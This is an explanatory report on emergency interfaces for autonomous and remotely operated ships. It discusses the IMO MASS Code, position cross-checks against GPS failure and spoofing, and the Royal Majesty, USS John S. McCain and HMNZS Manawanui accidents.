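# Human-machine interfaces for emergencies on autonomous ships

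## Emergencies on ships that steer themselves

An autonomous ship can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary set of rules for cargo ships that took effect in July 2026. The Code belongs to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for international shipping, which calls these vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. The Code applies the term only to ships on which autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do. Automation alone, such as the autopilots merchant ships have had for about a century, does not make a ship a MASS.

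Some of that work moves to a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. A qualified person who does this is called a remote operator. The human-machine interface consists of the screens, alarms and controls through which the operator receives information from the ship and sends it commands. The operator may need little from the interface in normal running, but when the ship meets something its systems cannot handle, the operator depends on it to see the problem, judge whether the systems have assessed it correctly, and act in time.

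### An engine failure with nobody aboard

A hypothetical container ship with no people on board is halfway through a narrow strait, making 8 knots, when its main engine stops. The setting could resemble the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*'s route, which The News International's *First electric autonomous cargo ship launched in Norway* describes as a narrow fjord with two bridges, currents, and heavy traffic of merchant ships, pleasure craft and kayaks.

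A ship that loses propulsion at 8 knots is covering about 250 metres a minute and slows only gradually. Without the propeller's wash, its rudder soon has little effect. If the current pushes the ship sideways at one knot towards a shore 300 metres away, it will run aground in about ten minutes.

The control system on board registers that the shaft has stopped turning and has good data on the ship's position, speed and heading, but it may have no data on why the shaft stopped. If a second motor lets the ship carry on slowly within its operational envelope (the description of what the whole ship can do safely, and of its limits), the ship is in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay inside the envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, such as lying at anchor, and the system notifies the operator. Anchoring in a strait has its own dangers,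 such as a cable on the seabed or another ship close astern.

As long as the data link works, the remote operator has an alarm, engine readings, a chart and camera pictures. The operator cannot send anyone to the engine room to look, but can try to restart the engine, order the anchor dropped, call for a tug, and warn the vessel traffic service (VTS), the shore service that monitors ship traffic in the area.

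People on nearby ships know the least about the emergency. They see a radar echo slowing down and, if the system or the operator has switched them on, two red lights signalling that the ship cannot manoeuvre. They may not know that the bridge is empty, and if a captain radios the ship, somebody ashore needs to answer. Small craft may have to keep clear on their own. According to The News International, a large vessel can warn a kayak but cannot manoeuvre away from it, even with its engine running. Current autonomous systems, in turn, cannot adequately perceive or interpret the state of other vessels, according to a literature review by Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*.

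If the operator now takes the steering away from the automatic system, that is an override, which means taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. Handover is the wider term for any transfer of control between machine and human, or between two control positions, such as two desks in the same centre. The Code defines override but not handover. Under the Code, whoever assumes control should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. In this strait the operator has ten minutes at most, and will spend some of that time working out what has happened.

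### Four degrees, or a mode for each function

Before it wrote the Code, the IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, give them as follows:

1. A ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it, though some operations may be automatic.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
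3. A remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale gives a whole ship a single degree, which does not fit real ships well. *Marit*, an electric freight ship that crosses the Oslofjord, is one of three Norwegian ships known from published accounts to have moved their chief engineer ashore. Two people remain aboard, so its bridge belongs in the first degree and its engine room in the second. The appropriate degree can also change during a voyage. Song and colleagues point out that a ship might cross open sea with hardly any human intervention and then need close oversight as it approaches port. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan of this kind for a very large ore carrier, whose officers would leave the bridge empty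 only under defined low-risk conditions in the open ocean.

The Code instead uses modes of operation, meaning the conditions under which a ship's functions run: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. A description of the modes must state which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or software performs each one, who supervises it, and where they are. In the strait, knowing that the software still controls the rudder while a shore engineer controls the engine helps an operator much more than knowing that the ship is "degree 3".

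The finer description is more complex, though, because five functions that can each be under crew, remote or autonomous control allow 243 combinations. A real ship would use only a few of them, but the operator still has to know which one applies now, and being mistaken about this (mode confusion) has contributed to accidents on crewed ships.

### What an operator ashore has to work with

Human-factors researchers call an operator's grasp of events situation awareness and divide it into three levels. The American engineer Mica Endsley set out the best-known form of this scheme in 1995, and the Code's definition follows the same pattern. At the lowest level, perception, the operator notices that the shaft has stopped and the speed is falling. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that the ship is about to lose its steering and that the current is carrying it towards the shore.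 At the highest, projection, the operator judges that the ship will ground in ten minutes, or cross the path of a ferry in four.

The distinction matters for design because each level fails differently. A louder alarm helps someone who has not noticed that the engine has stopped, but not someone who has noticed and wrongly thinks there is an hour to spare. Saghafian and colleagues summarise a 2025 simulator study by Madsen and others, in which nautical students and licensed navigators used displays that explained a collision-avoidance system's reasoning through labels, diagrams and simulations. The displays improved awareness, especially at the projection level, but too much of this information sometimes made people passive, and they let the system decide.

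Operators who move ashore lose much of the sensory information that supports perception, the lowest level of situation awareness. An officer on the bridge feels the vibration stop when an engine fails and the deck lean in a turn. An engineer can hear a failing bearing or smell an overheated cable before any sensor passes its limit, and looking out of the window shows distance and movement at once, without a camera's fixed angle. Saghafian and colleagues describe the move ashore as replacing direct sensory perception with transmitted data. Copying the bridge's equipment ashore does not make up for this loss. In a 2018 study by Man and others, which Saghafian and colleagues also review, participants monitored six cargo ships from ashore with ordinary electronic charts, radar and closed-circuit television. Because these tools had not been adapted for use on land, they reduced situation awareness,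 slowed decisions, made information difficult to verify and made participants more inclined to accept what the automation told them.

Some operators are happier with the arrangement. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* quotes a technician at the remote operations centre in Horten, Norway, who found the work almost like standing on the bridge and said that dialogue with the crew made it work. The crew can currently report the smell of smoke by radio, for example, but the project aims to bring them ashore too, which is a good reason for caution.

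### The ironies of automation

Better cameras would not solve an older problem, which the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator a scattered set of remaining tasks, including the hardest ones. Without practice, the operator's manual skill fades, and so does their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Watching the automation does not maintain these abilities, and even a motivated person can watch a display closely for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

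As a machine becomes more reliable, the person who has to take over from it gets less practice and is left with the problems it could not solve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone, may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first people to supervise automation rely on skills they learned through manual operation, which their successors will not have. Today's remote operators can come from ships' bridges and engine rooms, but it is less clear where their successors will learn to handle a ship without power in a current.

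Song and colleagues cite a framework in which human monitoring diminishes as trust in the ship grows. Bainbridge's argument implies that operators would be least ready to take over at that point. Under the Code, operators should be able and prepared at all times to take over autonomous functions, which leaves little room for reduced monitoring.

An engineer who supervises three ships should meet about three times as many faults as a colleague who supervises one, which is useful practice, but faults can also occur on several ships at once. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes how SEAMLESS, a European research project, addresses this by passing responsibility for some of the problems to another remote crew. That adds a handover during an emergency, to people who were not watching the ship when the trouble began.

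### Which ships sail this way in late 2026

Most vessels that sail with nobody aboard are small and do survey or surveillance work. Reach Remote 1, which maps and inspects the seabed, is 24 metres long. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that its owner, Reach Subsea, had to convince the authorities that the company's control was at least as good as on crewed vessels. The company's first two uncrewed vessels now sail in the North Sea and in Australian waters. In June 2026 a British craft, *Pioneer*, spent more than 100 hours offshore, controlled from Plymouth, without anyone touching it, according to MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data*. The survey company Ocean Infinity runs coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East in a similar way. Haagensen (2026), an Ocean Infinity executive, stresses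 in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that operators ashore watch these vessels and step in when required.

Cargo ships have been slower to become autonomous. Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplies *Yara Birkeland*'s technology, planned fully autonomous operation for 2020. Kasimatis notes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that the ship has instead run under human supervision since 2022. Its owners are moving the crew ashore one job at a time. In July 2025 the Horten centre won approval to run one ship with a shore-based engineer. It won approval for two ships that October and began a trial with three in February 2026: *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Marit*'s sister ship *Therese*. By the summer, according to Krogness, one engineer ashore oversaw three ships sailing without a chief engineer. *Marit* had two people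 on board. The navigator is to move ashore next, then the captain, if each step is approved.

Japan has gone further in automatic navigation on larger ships. Its MEGURI2040 project has four ships in commercial service, and The Nippon Foundation (2026), the charity that finances the project, gives their particulars:

| Ship | Type | Gross tonnage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger and car ferry | 942 | 66 m |
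| *Genbu* | Container ship | 5,689 | 135 m |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship | 11,413 | 174 m |
| *Mikage* | Container ship | 749 | 65 m |

Two shore centres support the four ships, and one of the centres is in a trailer that can be moved to safety after a disaster. The foundation rates the ships' navigation as equivalent to "Level 4", which means a voyage in designated waters without human intervention. Level 4 comes from a different scale than the IMO's fourth degree, and the two are not the same. On the Level 4 scale, a Level 5 ship could pilot itself anywhere.

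Ships that steer themselves may still carry crews. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls these voyages "crewless" but does not give the number of people on board. Other accounts suggest that crews are present. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that when the ferry entered service in December 2025, its operator intended to make full use of the autonomous functions once crew members knew the system better. An earlier statement by The Nippon Foundation (2026) also says that the shore centres give crews new ways of working. "Crewless" probably refers to what the navigation system can do.

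If the engine on *Marit* failed today, two people aboard could therefore take control. This is sensible, but it means the larger ships have provided little experience of emergencies that people ashore must handle alone. Most of the evidence has to come from accidents on highly automated crewed ships, and from trials and simulators.

### Three problems for the designer

The operator in the strait must first work out whether the alarm is true. A failed sensor can report that the shaft has stopped when it is still turning, or miss a real stoppage. The operator can find out with an independent check that does not share the sensor, software or assumption being tested. Here, the ship's speed by satellite or its wake on a camera would do. People are not good at this unaided. In a survey of 69 Swedish pilots that Saghafian and colleagues review, many used and valued a tool that predicts a ship's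 course, but they often had no formal training in it and struggled to detect sensor errors. A designer has to decide what the check is, and whether procedure requires it or it happens only when someone becomes suspicious.

In an emergency, control changes hands, perhaps several times in a few minutes. The system goes into a fallback state, the engineer takes control of the machinery, the navigator overrides the steering, and a second crew may take over the first crew's other ships. A person who believes the software is still steering will not steer, so the interface has to show each of them who or what controls every function, and show each change as it happens.

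The remaining problem is showing operators how serious an emergency is. An engineer with three ships on one screen cannot study all of them. Kongsberg's design for Horten has a combined view of the three and a "high attention mode" for a ship in trouble. Dashboards that work like traffic lights are among the next tools planned there. A red light is useful only if it means the same thing to every operator on every ship and the operator knows how to respond.

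## How the Royal Majesty ran aground without an independent position check

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed it was in the shipping lane to Boston, 17 miles from its actual position. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear, and the engines, steering and radar all worked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The problem began about 33 hours before the grounding, when an antenna cable came loose.

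### The cable and the silent switch

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June for a voyage of about 41 hours. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. Soon after departure the navigator compared the GPS position with that of Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land. The two agreed to within about a mile, which was normal near Bermuda. Within the hour the GPS cable had pulled out of its connection at the antenna. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. The NTSB could not establish what had loosened it.

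Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It started from the last known position and estimated each new one from the ship's speed and compass heading, without accounting for sideways drift. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot, so the error had grown to 17 miles by the following night.

The receiver signalled the switch in four ways:

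- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch.
- It displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters on a screen 9 centimetres wide, and kept them there.
- It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid.
- It closed an electrical switch meant for a loud external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The GPS receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its track. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellite signals would send blank or frozen positions, while Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any autopilot would read the mark.

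### Twelve chances to notice

The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, because GPS reception had often failed for a few minutes at a time. During those failures, the map jumped and an autopilot alarm usually sounded. On this voyage the map stayed steady and no alarm sounded, so the officers had no reason to suspect the GPS unless they looked at something else.

The watch officers had other ways to check the ship's position. At about 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the "BA" buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer took over at 20:00 and never found the next buoy, "BB", but told the master that he had seen it. He later testified that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps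 the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer only acknowledged each report and took no action.

| Check | Separate from the GPS receiver? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's chirp and letters | No | Brief, small and in another room |
| Autopilot alarm if GPS and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by 200 m | Not after the switch | Both now used the same compass and speed data |
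| Autopilot alarm if the ship was 200 m off track | No | The autopilot kept the false position on the track |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | No | Officers copied them from the GPS |
| Master's visits to the bridge | No | He looked at the chart and the console map |
| Loran-C position | Yes | Officers kept it as a backup, and the autopilot used one receiver at a time |
| Depth alarm | Yes | Someone had left it at the harbour setting of 0 m, not the usual 3 m |
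| "BA" buoy on radar | In part | The officer identified it by the GPS position |
| "BB" buoy | Yes | The second officer explained its absence away |
| Radar picture of Nantucket | Yes | One radar was off and the other on a 6-mile range |
| Lookouts' reports | Yes | The second officer did not follow them up |
| Radio call from a fishing boat | Yes | It conveyed no urgency and was mixed with talk in Portuguese |

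The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, but by then the GPS position must have been off by around 14 miles. The NTSB found no sign of a Loran-C fault and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. If the depth alarm had been set correctly, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

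A printer at the back of the bridge was logging a GPS course that alternated between 197° and 000°, while the ship steered about 336°. Comparing the two courses would have exposed the fault on the first afternoon.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, the company's training, and the design of the bridge system and its procedures. It makes little sense to single out one of these. The second officer behaved badly, but for the first 31 hours he was only one of several people who failed to notice the position error. The others included an experienced master who often visited the bridge and asked sensible questions.

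### What makes a check independent

An independent check needs a separate sensor. The autopilot's 200-metre alarm had one when the voyage began, because it compared satellite positions with dead reckoning. It lost that independence when the receiver switched to dead reckoning too, and nobody had touched the alarm. A designer therefore has to establish which sensors lie behind each side of a comparison in every mode, including the backup modes. (A later section covers the calculation of how much a shared fault weakens a safeguard.)

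An independent position check also needs separate processing. In May 2022 the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* had three GPS units as it passed through the Great Barrier Reef with a pilot aboard. According to the ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024), one unit began to give false positions, probably because of an antenna fault, which reached the electronic chart, the radars and the ship's position broadcasts. The pilot had brought a portable navigation unit but had not set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally clear by 1,500 metres before the pilot noticed that a navigation light on the reef was showing red, its danger colour. A vessel traffic service (VTS) operator ashore had seen an unusual grounding alert and judged it an error.

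A shared assumption is the easiest of the three to overlook. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* used radar, which does not depend on satellites, and the echo was real. But he identified it as the "BA" buoy because the GPS position put that buoy there, so the radar seemed to confirm a position he had already assumed was correct. A depth reading or a Loran-C position would have tested the GPS position without relying on that assumption.

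### What makes a check systematic

More than half of the chances in the table involved a source separate from the GPS. The officers had the information, but no effective rule made them compare it. The cruise line required a position check at least every 30 minutes without specifying how to make it, and the master required hourly plots. Neither requirement called for a second source or set a limit on how much the positions could differ. A more specific rule required officers to call the master if a buoy failed to appear on time, but the second officer broke it.

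A systematic position check needs a set interval or trigger, a threshold for disagreement between sources, and a required action when that threshold is exceeded. Current guidance covers some of this. *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1* (2024), an official British notice, tells watchkeepers to verify positions by other methods, including non-electronic ones. *Guidance on risks associated with GNSS spoofing and GNSS jamming*, from the international federation of shipmasters' associations (IFSMA), adds that company procedures should define the methods and frequency of these checks.

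The right interval and threshold depend on how much room the ship has. Suppose that a position error grows at speed *v*, that someone compares two sources every *t* hours, that they tolerate a difference of *D*, and that they need *r* hours to respond. If the second source is accurate, the error when they have responded is at most:

*D* + *v* × (*t* + *r*)

For the *Royal Majesty*, the drift rate *v* was about half a knot. If the officers had compared the ship's position with Loran-C every hour, with a tolerance of 2 miles and a quarter of an hour to respond, the error would have reached at most about 2.6 miles. If the drift had been steady, they would have found the fault on the first evening, a full day before the grounding.

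### A position check for a remote operator

In the strait described earlier, a one-knot current was pushing a ship about 31 metres a minute towards a shore 300 metres away. With a tolerance of 50 metres and three minutes to respond, a comparison every minute limits the error to about 175 metres, while a comparison every ten minutes allows 450 metres, enough to put the ship aground. An operator cannot make a careful comparison every minute, so software has to do it, and the operator's own checks have to be timed for when they add something.

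A procedure for this ship might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative and would need trials.

1. **Second source.** Software on board calculates a position from radar ranges and bearings to at least two charted fixed objects, using no satellite data. It also compares the measured depth with the chart, corrected for the tide.
2. **Interval.** It compares this position with the satellite position every minute near land and every ten minutes in open water. It also does so after every handover and every change in the source of position data.
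3. **Threshold.** The limit is 50 metres in the strait. At sea it is wider, depending on how accurate the second source is there.
4. **Display.** The operator sees both positions, the sensors behind each, and the time of the last comparison. If the second source drops out, the display changes to "position unchecked" and an alert sounds.
5. **Action.** On a mismatch, an alarm sounds until the operator responds. The operator slows the ship if it can still steer safely, and obtains a third position, either from the VTS's shore radar or from camera bearings on a landmark. If the operator cannot settle the matter within three minutes, the ship enters its fallback state.
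6. **Personal check.** Before departure, before each narrow passage and at each handover, the operator identifies a landmark on camera by its charted appearance and records it.

The fallback state must not rely on the disputed position. If the satellite position is wrong, a ship that uses it to hold its place would stay in the wrong place or steer toward a false one.

Radar may not be an independent check either. The insurer Gard warns in The Nautical Institute's *GNSS disruption* (2025) that radar, gyrocompass and autopilot can all take satellite data, so interference can affect them too. The installer could test for this dependence during sea trials by disconnecting the satellite antenna and seeing which displays change and which alarms sound. On the *Royal Majesty*, this test would have shown the receiver switching to dead reckoning while the autopilot carried on as before.

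### Satellite interference in 2025 and 2026

Jamming and spoofing are now a bigger part of the problem than loose cables. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and may raise no alarm. The Nautical Institute advises navigators to treat GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts as a single source, because their signals are similarly weak and use overlapping frequencies. A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would have caught the *Royal Majesty*'s fault, but it offers little protection against jamming or spoofing that affects every receiver on the ship.

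Interference is common. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, affecting 124,235 different vessels, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. In the Strait of Hormuz alone, jamming affected 970 ships a day in June 2026, an expert told a British parliamentary hearing covered in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast over about ten weeks from November 2024 and found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

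GPS interference also happens far from any war. In January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages within an hour. All reached port safely, and the likely cause was an American GPS test (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*).

The best-known accident is the grounding of *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship, near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Two tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, attributed it to GPS interference (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). Pole Star called it jamming but described false signals, which is spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of spoofing at the same place in January 2025. According to the trade magazine Inside GNSS, the ship's owner has not publicly confirmed the cause, and the shipping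 association BIMCO writes only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Interference in the area is well documented and likely caused the grounding, but the ship's broadcasts cannot show what the officers saw on their screens or what they compared it with.

The ship's broadcast position jumped to a point about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). A simple comparison could have shown the officers that something was wrong. Because the ship was so close to port, they could also have used radar ranges to the coast to find its actual position.

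Raymaker and colleagues flagged a position if it was on land, if it implied a speed above 60 knots, or if it was more than 5 kilometres from the position projected from the ship's previous movement. Software on a ship could run the same three tests. They are easy to run and would catch crude spoofing, but they only detect implausible movement and don't use a second sensor. Off California, one container ship's false speed exceeded 100 knots and would have failed the speed test. A tanker's false speed rose to just over 30 knots, which is far too fast for a tanker but within the 60-knot limit. The *Royal Majesty* would have passed all three tests because its false position moved smoothly up the correct shipping lane at a reasonable speed.

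Another Red Sea case resembles the *Royal Majesty* more closely. Gard describes an unnamed ship whose crew knew they had lost GPS and navigated by the electronic chart's estimated position. Hours later they noticed a strange colour in the water, mistook coral for seaweed, and hit it at 11.3 knots, more than 40 miles from their estimated position. An alarm for lost GPS would not have helped the crew, who lacked a second position to check the estimate against.

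In May 2025 the European Union's naval force in the Red Sea, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), advised ships to consider non-electronic means of finding their position. UKMTO (2025), a British office that monitors merchant shipping, repeated the advice in October for the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. On an uncrewed ship, nobody can take a compass bearing from the bridge wing. The remote operator can use cameras, radar and depth readings instead, if the designers have made them work without satellites.

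### More checks, more work

Extra checks take attention. An engineer or navigator who watches three ships and checks each one's position every ten minutes, at two minutes per check, would spend 36 minutes of every hour on checking. Such work soon becomes mechanical. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers faithfully plotted their position every hour, and the row of marks on the chart probably reassured the master.

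Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, offer some support for this worry. They coded 569 decisions from official reports on 30 groundings since 2012 and found two main patterns. In "passive navigation", a lone watchkeeper relied on automation and left available information unused. In "overloaded navigation", people were busy, communicated poorly and acted late. More manual checks might help the first group but harm the second, which is a good reason not to prescribe a long list of checks for everyone. The study covers only accidents, so it cannot show how often these patterns occur on voyages that end safely.

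Software can make the comparison continuously and call the operator only when the sources disagree. The NTSB recommended this in 1997, along with alarms that sound until someone silences them. In its own manual, STN Atlas had warned that a navigator might lose interest in a faultless system and had proposed automating the supervision as well. Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships, are now starting to adopt the idea. In October 2026 the Japanese society ClassNK extended its guidelines to systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew, PortNews reports.

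I think the reply works for routine comparisons, but I have a serious reservation because the *Royal Majesty* already had software that compared two positions and sounded an alarm only when they didn't match.

 

The officers had come to treat the lack of an alarm as proof that the GPS was working. An operator ashore needs to know whether the position sources agree or are not being compared at all, so the procedure above raises a separate alert when the second source is missing. The comparison also needs regular testing. Once a watch, the software could add a false offset of a few hundred metres to a copy of the satellite position that does not feed the steering, and the operator would confirm that the alarm sounds. This takes less than a minute per ship and gives the operator practice in responding to an alarm that might otherwise not sound for years.

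## Mistaken control modes on USS John S. McCain and HMNZS Manawanui

The crews of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in 2017 and the New Zealand survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* in 2024 were mistaken about who or what was steering, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* were mistaken only about the mode of their GPS receiver. The machinery worked on both naval ships, but the crews concluded that it had failed and spent the few minutes they had on the wrong problem.

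### Five places to steer from

The *McCain* had a touch-screen control system that the US Navy bought partly so that fewer sailors could run a destroyer's bridge. Its main console had two positions side by side, the helm and the lee helm. The sailor at the helm had a wheel and could also work the throttles, or a second sailor at the lee helm could take over the throttles. The crew could also transfer steering to the lee helm, to two other stations on the bridge, or to aft steering, a backup station near the stern.

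In the normal, computer-assisted mode on USS John S. McCain, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering between them. In backup manual mode, any other station could take control at any time without asking. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that this allowed sailors elsewhere to steer without waiting for a reply if an attack destroyed the bridge.

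The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, used backup manual mode because he distrusted the rest of the system. The system raised 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about steering, and most were quickly fixed. Two other captains had agreed with him that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. At 04:36 on 21 August, after another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode. This gave him simpler, more direct control but removed the safeguard against a one-sided transfer, a danger that neither he nor the Navy clearly understood. The instruction manual on board was three years out of date.

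### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

Shortly before 05:20, the *McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* at nearly 20 knots in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The helmsman, who had steered the ship alone only six times before, was struggling to manage the wheel and the throttles at the same time. Sanchez told him to keep the wheel and transfer control of the throttles to the lee helm. Nobody had planned this transfer, and the crew had rarely practised it.

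The ship had two propeller shafts, and a sailor had to transfer each one separately from a drop-down menu. During this work the steering went to the lee helm as well. The log in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event | Seconds before collision |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm takes the steering; rudder moves to centre | 199 |
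| 05:20:47 | Lee helm takes the port shaft | 191 |
| 05:21 | Helmsman reports loss of steering | about 178 |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm takes the starboard shaft | 114 |
| 05:22:07 | Port shaft slows, starboard shaft does not | 111 |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes the steering | 57 |
| 05:23:16 | Helm takes it back | 42 |
| 05:23:24 | Lee helm matches the two throttles | 34 |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes the steering again | 31 |
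| 05:23:58 | *Alnic MC* strikes the port side | 0 |

The log lists four transfers of steering but numbers the last one as the fifth. Nobody has established who caused the transfer at 05:20:39, and all three sailors at the console denied touching anything that could have done it. The NTSB thought it was probably a one-sided takeover from the lee helm, according to its findings as reprinted in the magazine PassageMaker. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

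### Why working steering looked broken

The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counter a current. When the lee helm took over, the rudder moved to centre and the ship began to swing left. He turned the wheel both ways and nothing happened, so he reported a loss of steering, as his training required.

A label on both sailors' screens showed which station had control. Miller and colleagues describe it as a small box of green text, slightly larger than the 12-point type of an ordinary letter. Neither man noticed that it showed the lee helm in control. Sanchez remembered staring at a different instrument, which showed the rudder at zero while the ship turned left. That reading was also correct, but it made no sense to someone who thought the steering had failed.

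By then the turn had another cause, uneven thrust from the two propellers. While the helm controlled both shafts, the throttles were linked ("ganged"), so that moving one moved the other. The transfer broke the link. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to restore it, but investigators found that the shafts had continued to work separately. When Sanchez ordered 10 knots, only the port shaft slowed. For more than a minute the starboard propeller kept pushing the ship to the left, and the rate of turn rose from about a quarter of a degree a second to over half a degree.

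The crew responded as they would to a mechanical failure. They switched to the reserve steering units, which had no effect, and sent people to aft steering. The helm had a red emergency button that transferred control to the station where it was pressed. The NTSB concluded that pressing this button when the steering first seemed to fail would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

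Many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent control to the stern. When a sailor at aft steering pressed the button there, someone on the bridge pressed theirs to help, and took the steering back. The rudder order at aft steering was also set to 33 degrees left, and the sailor who took control did not check it first, so the rudder swung hard towards the danger.

Aft steering gained lasting control 31 seconds before the collision, and its order of 15 degrees right rudder almost stopped the turn within 17 seconds. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, which recounts the NTSB report, the destroyer could have cleared the tanker's bow until about 30 seconds before impact, but this would have required full astern and 35 degrees of rudder. The crew therefore regained steering with almost no time left to avoid the collision, and they did not know it was so close.

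### What the Navy changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman said the system had not played a major role. The sailors did make mistakes, but the chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour of instruction himself.

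The Navy sent every destroyer new instructions that warned of accidental transfers of control. The instructions also required captains to divide steering and throttles between two sailors whenever they used the system, as Sanchez had been trying to do. From late 2018, captains had to certify that their crews could transfer control. Naval Technology reports that the NTSB wanted destroyers to stay in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

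In August 2019 the Navy announced that mechanical controls would replace the touch screens from the following summer, according to Professional Mariner. Miller and colleagues describe a narrower plan for physical throttles and simplified touch screens, with refits for 32 existing destroyers over seven years.

Physical throttles should help with the mismatched shafts, because a sailor can see and feel two levers at different angles. They would help much less with the steering error, because the helmsman already had a physical wheel, which moved without steering the ship. The instructions on modes and transfers address that error more directly than new hardware does.

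### The autopilot on HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024 the *Manawanui* was surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, in winds of up to 25 knots. At about 18:15 the crew tried to turn to starboard, but the ship did not respond. It was then around half a nautical mile from the reef, according to *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (Crisp, 2025). The NZ Herald reports that the ship hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times. All 75 people aboard survived, and the ship sank the next day.

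The crew of the *Manawanui* tried to steer with its azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction, but this had no effect because the ship was still in autopilot mode (Schuler, 2025, *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*). The crew concluded that thruster control had failed. They also tried to stop the ship, but it sped up, according to gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight*. If the levers still set the thrusters' power while the autopilot set their direction, trying to brake would have pushed the ship forward, which would explain the acceleration.

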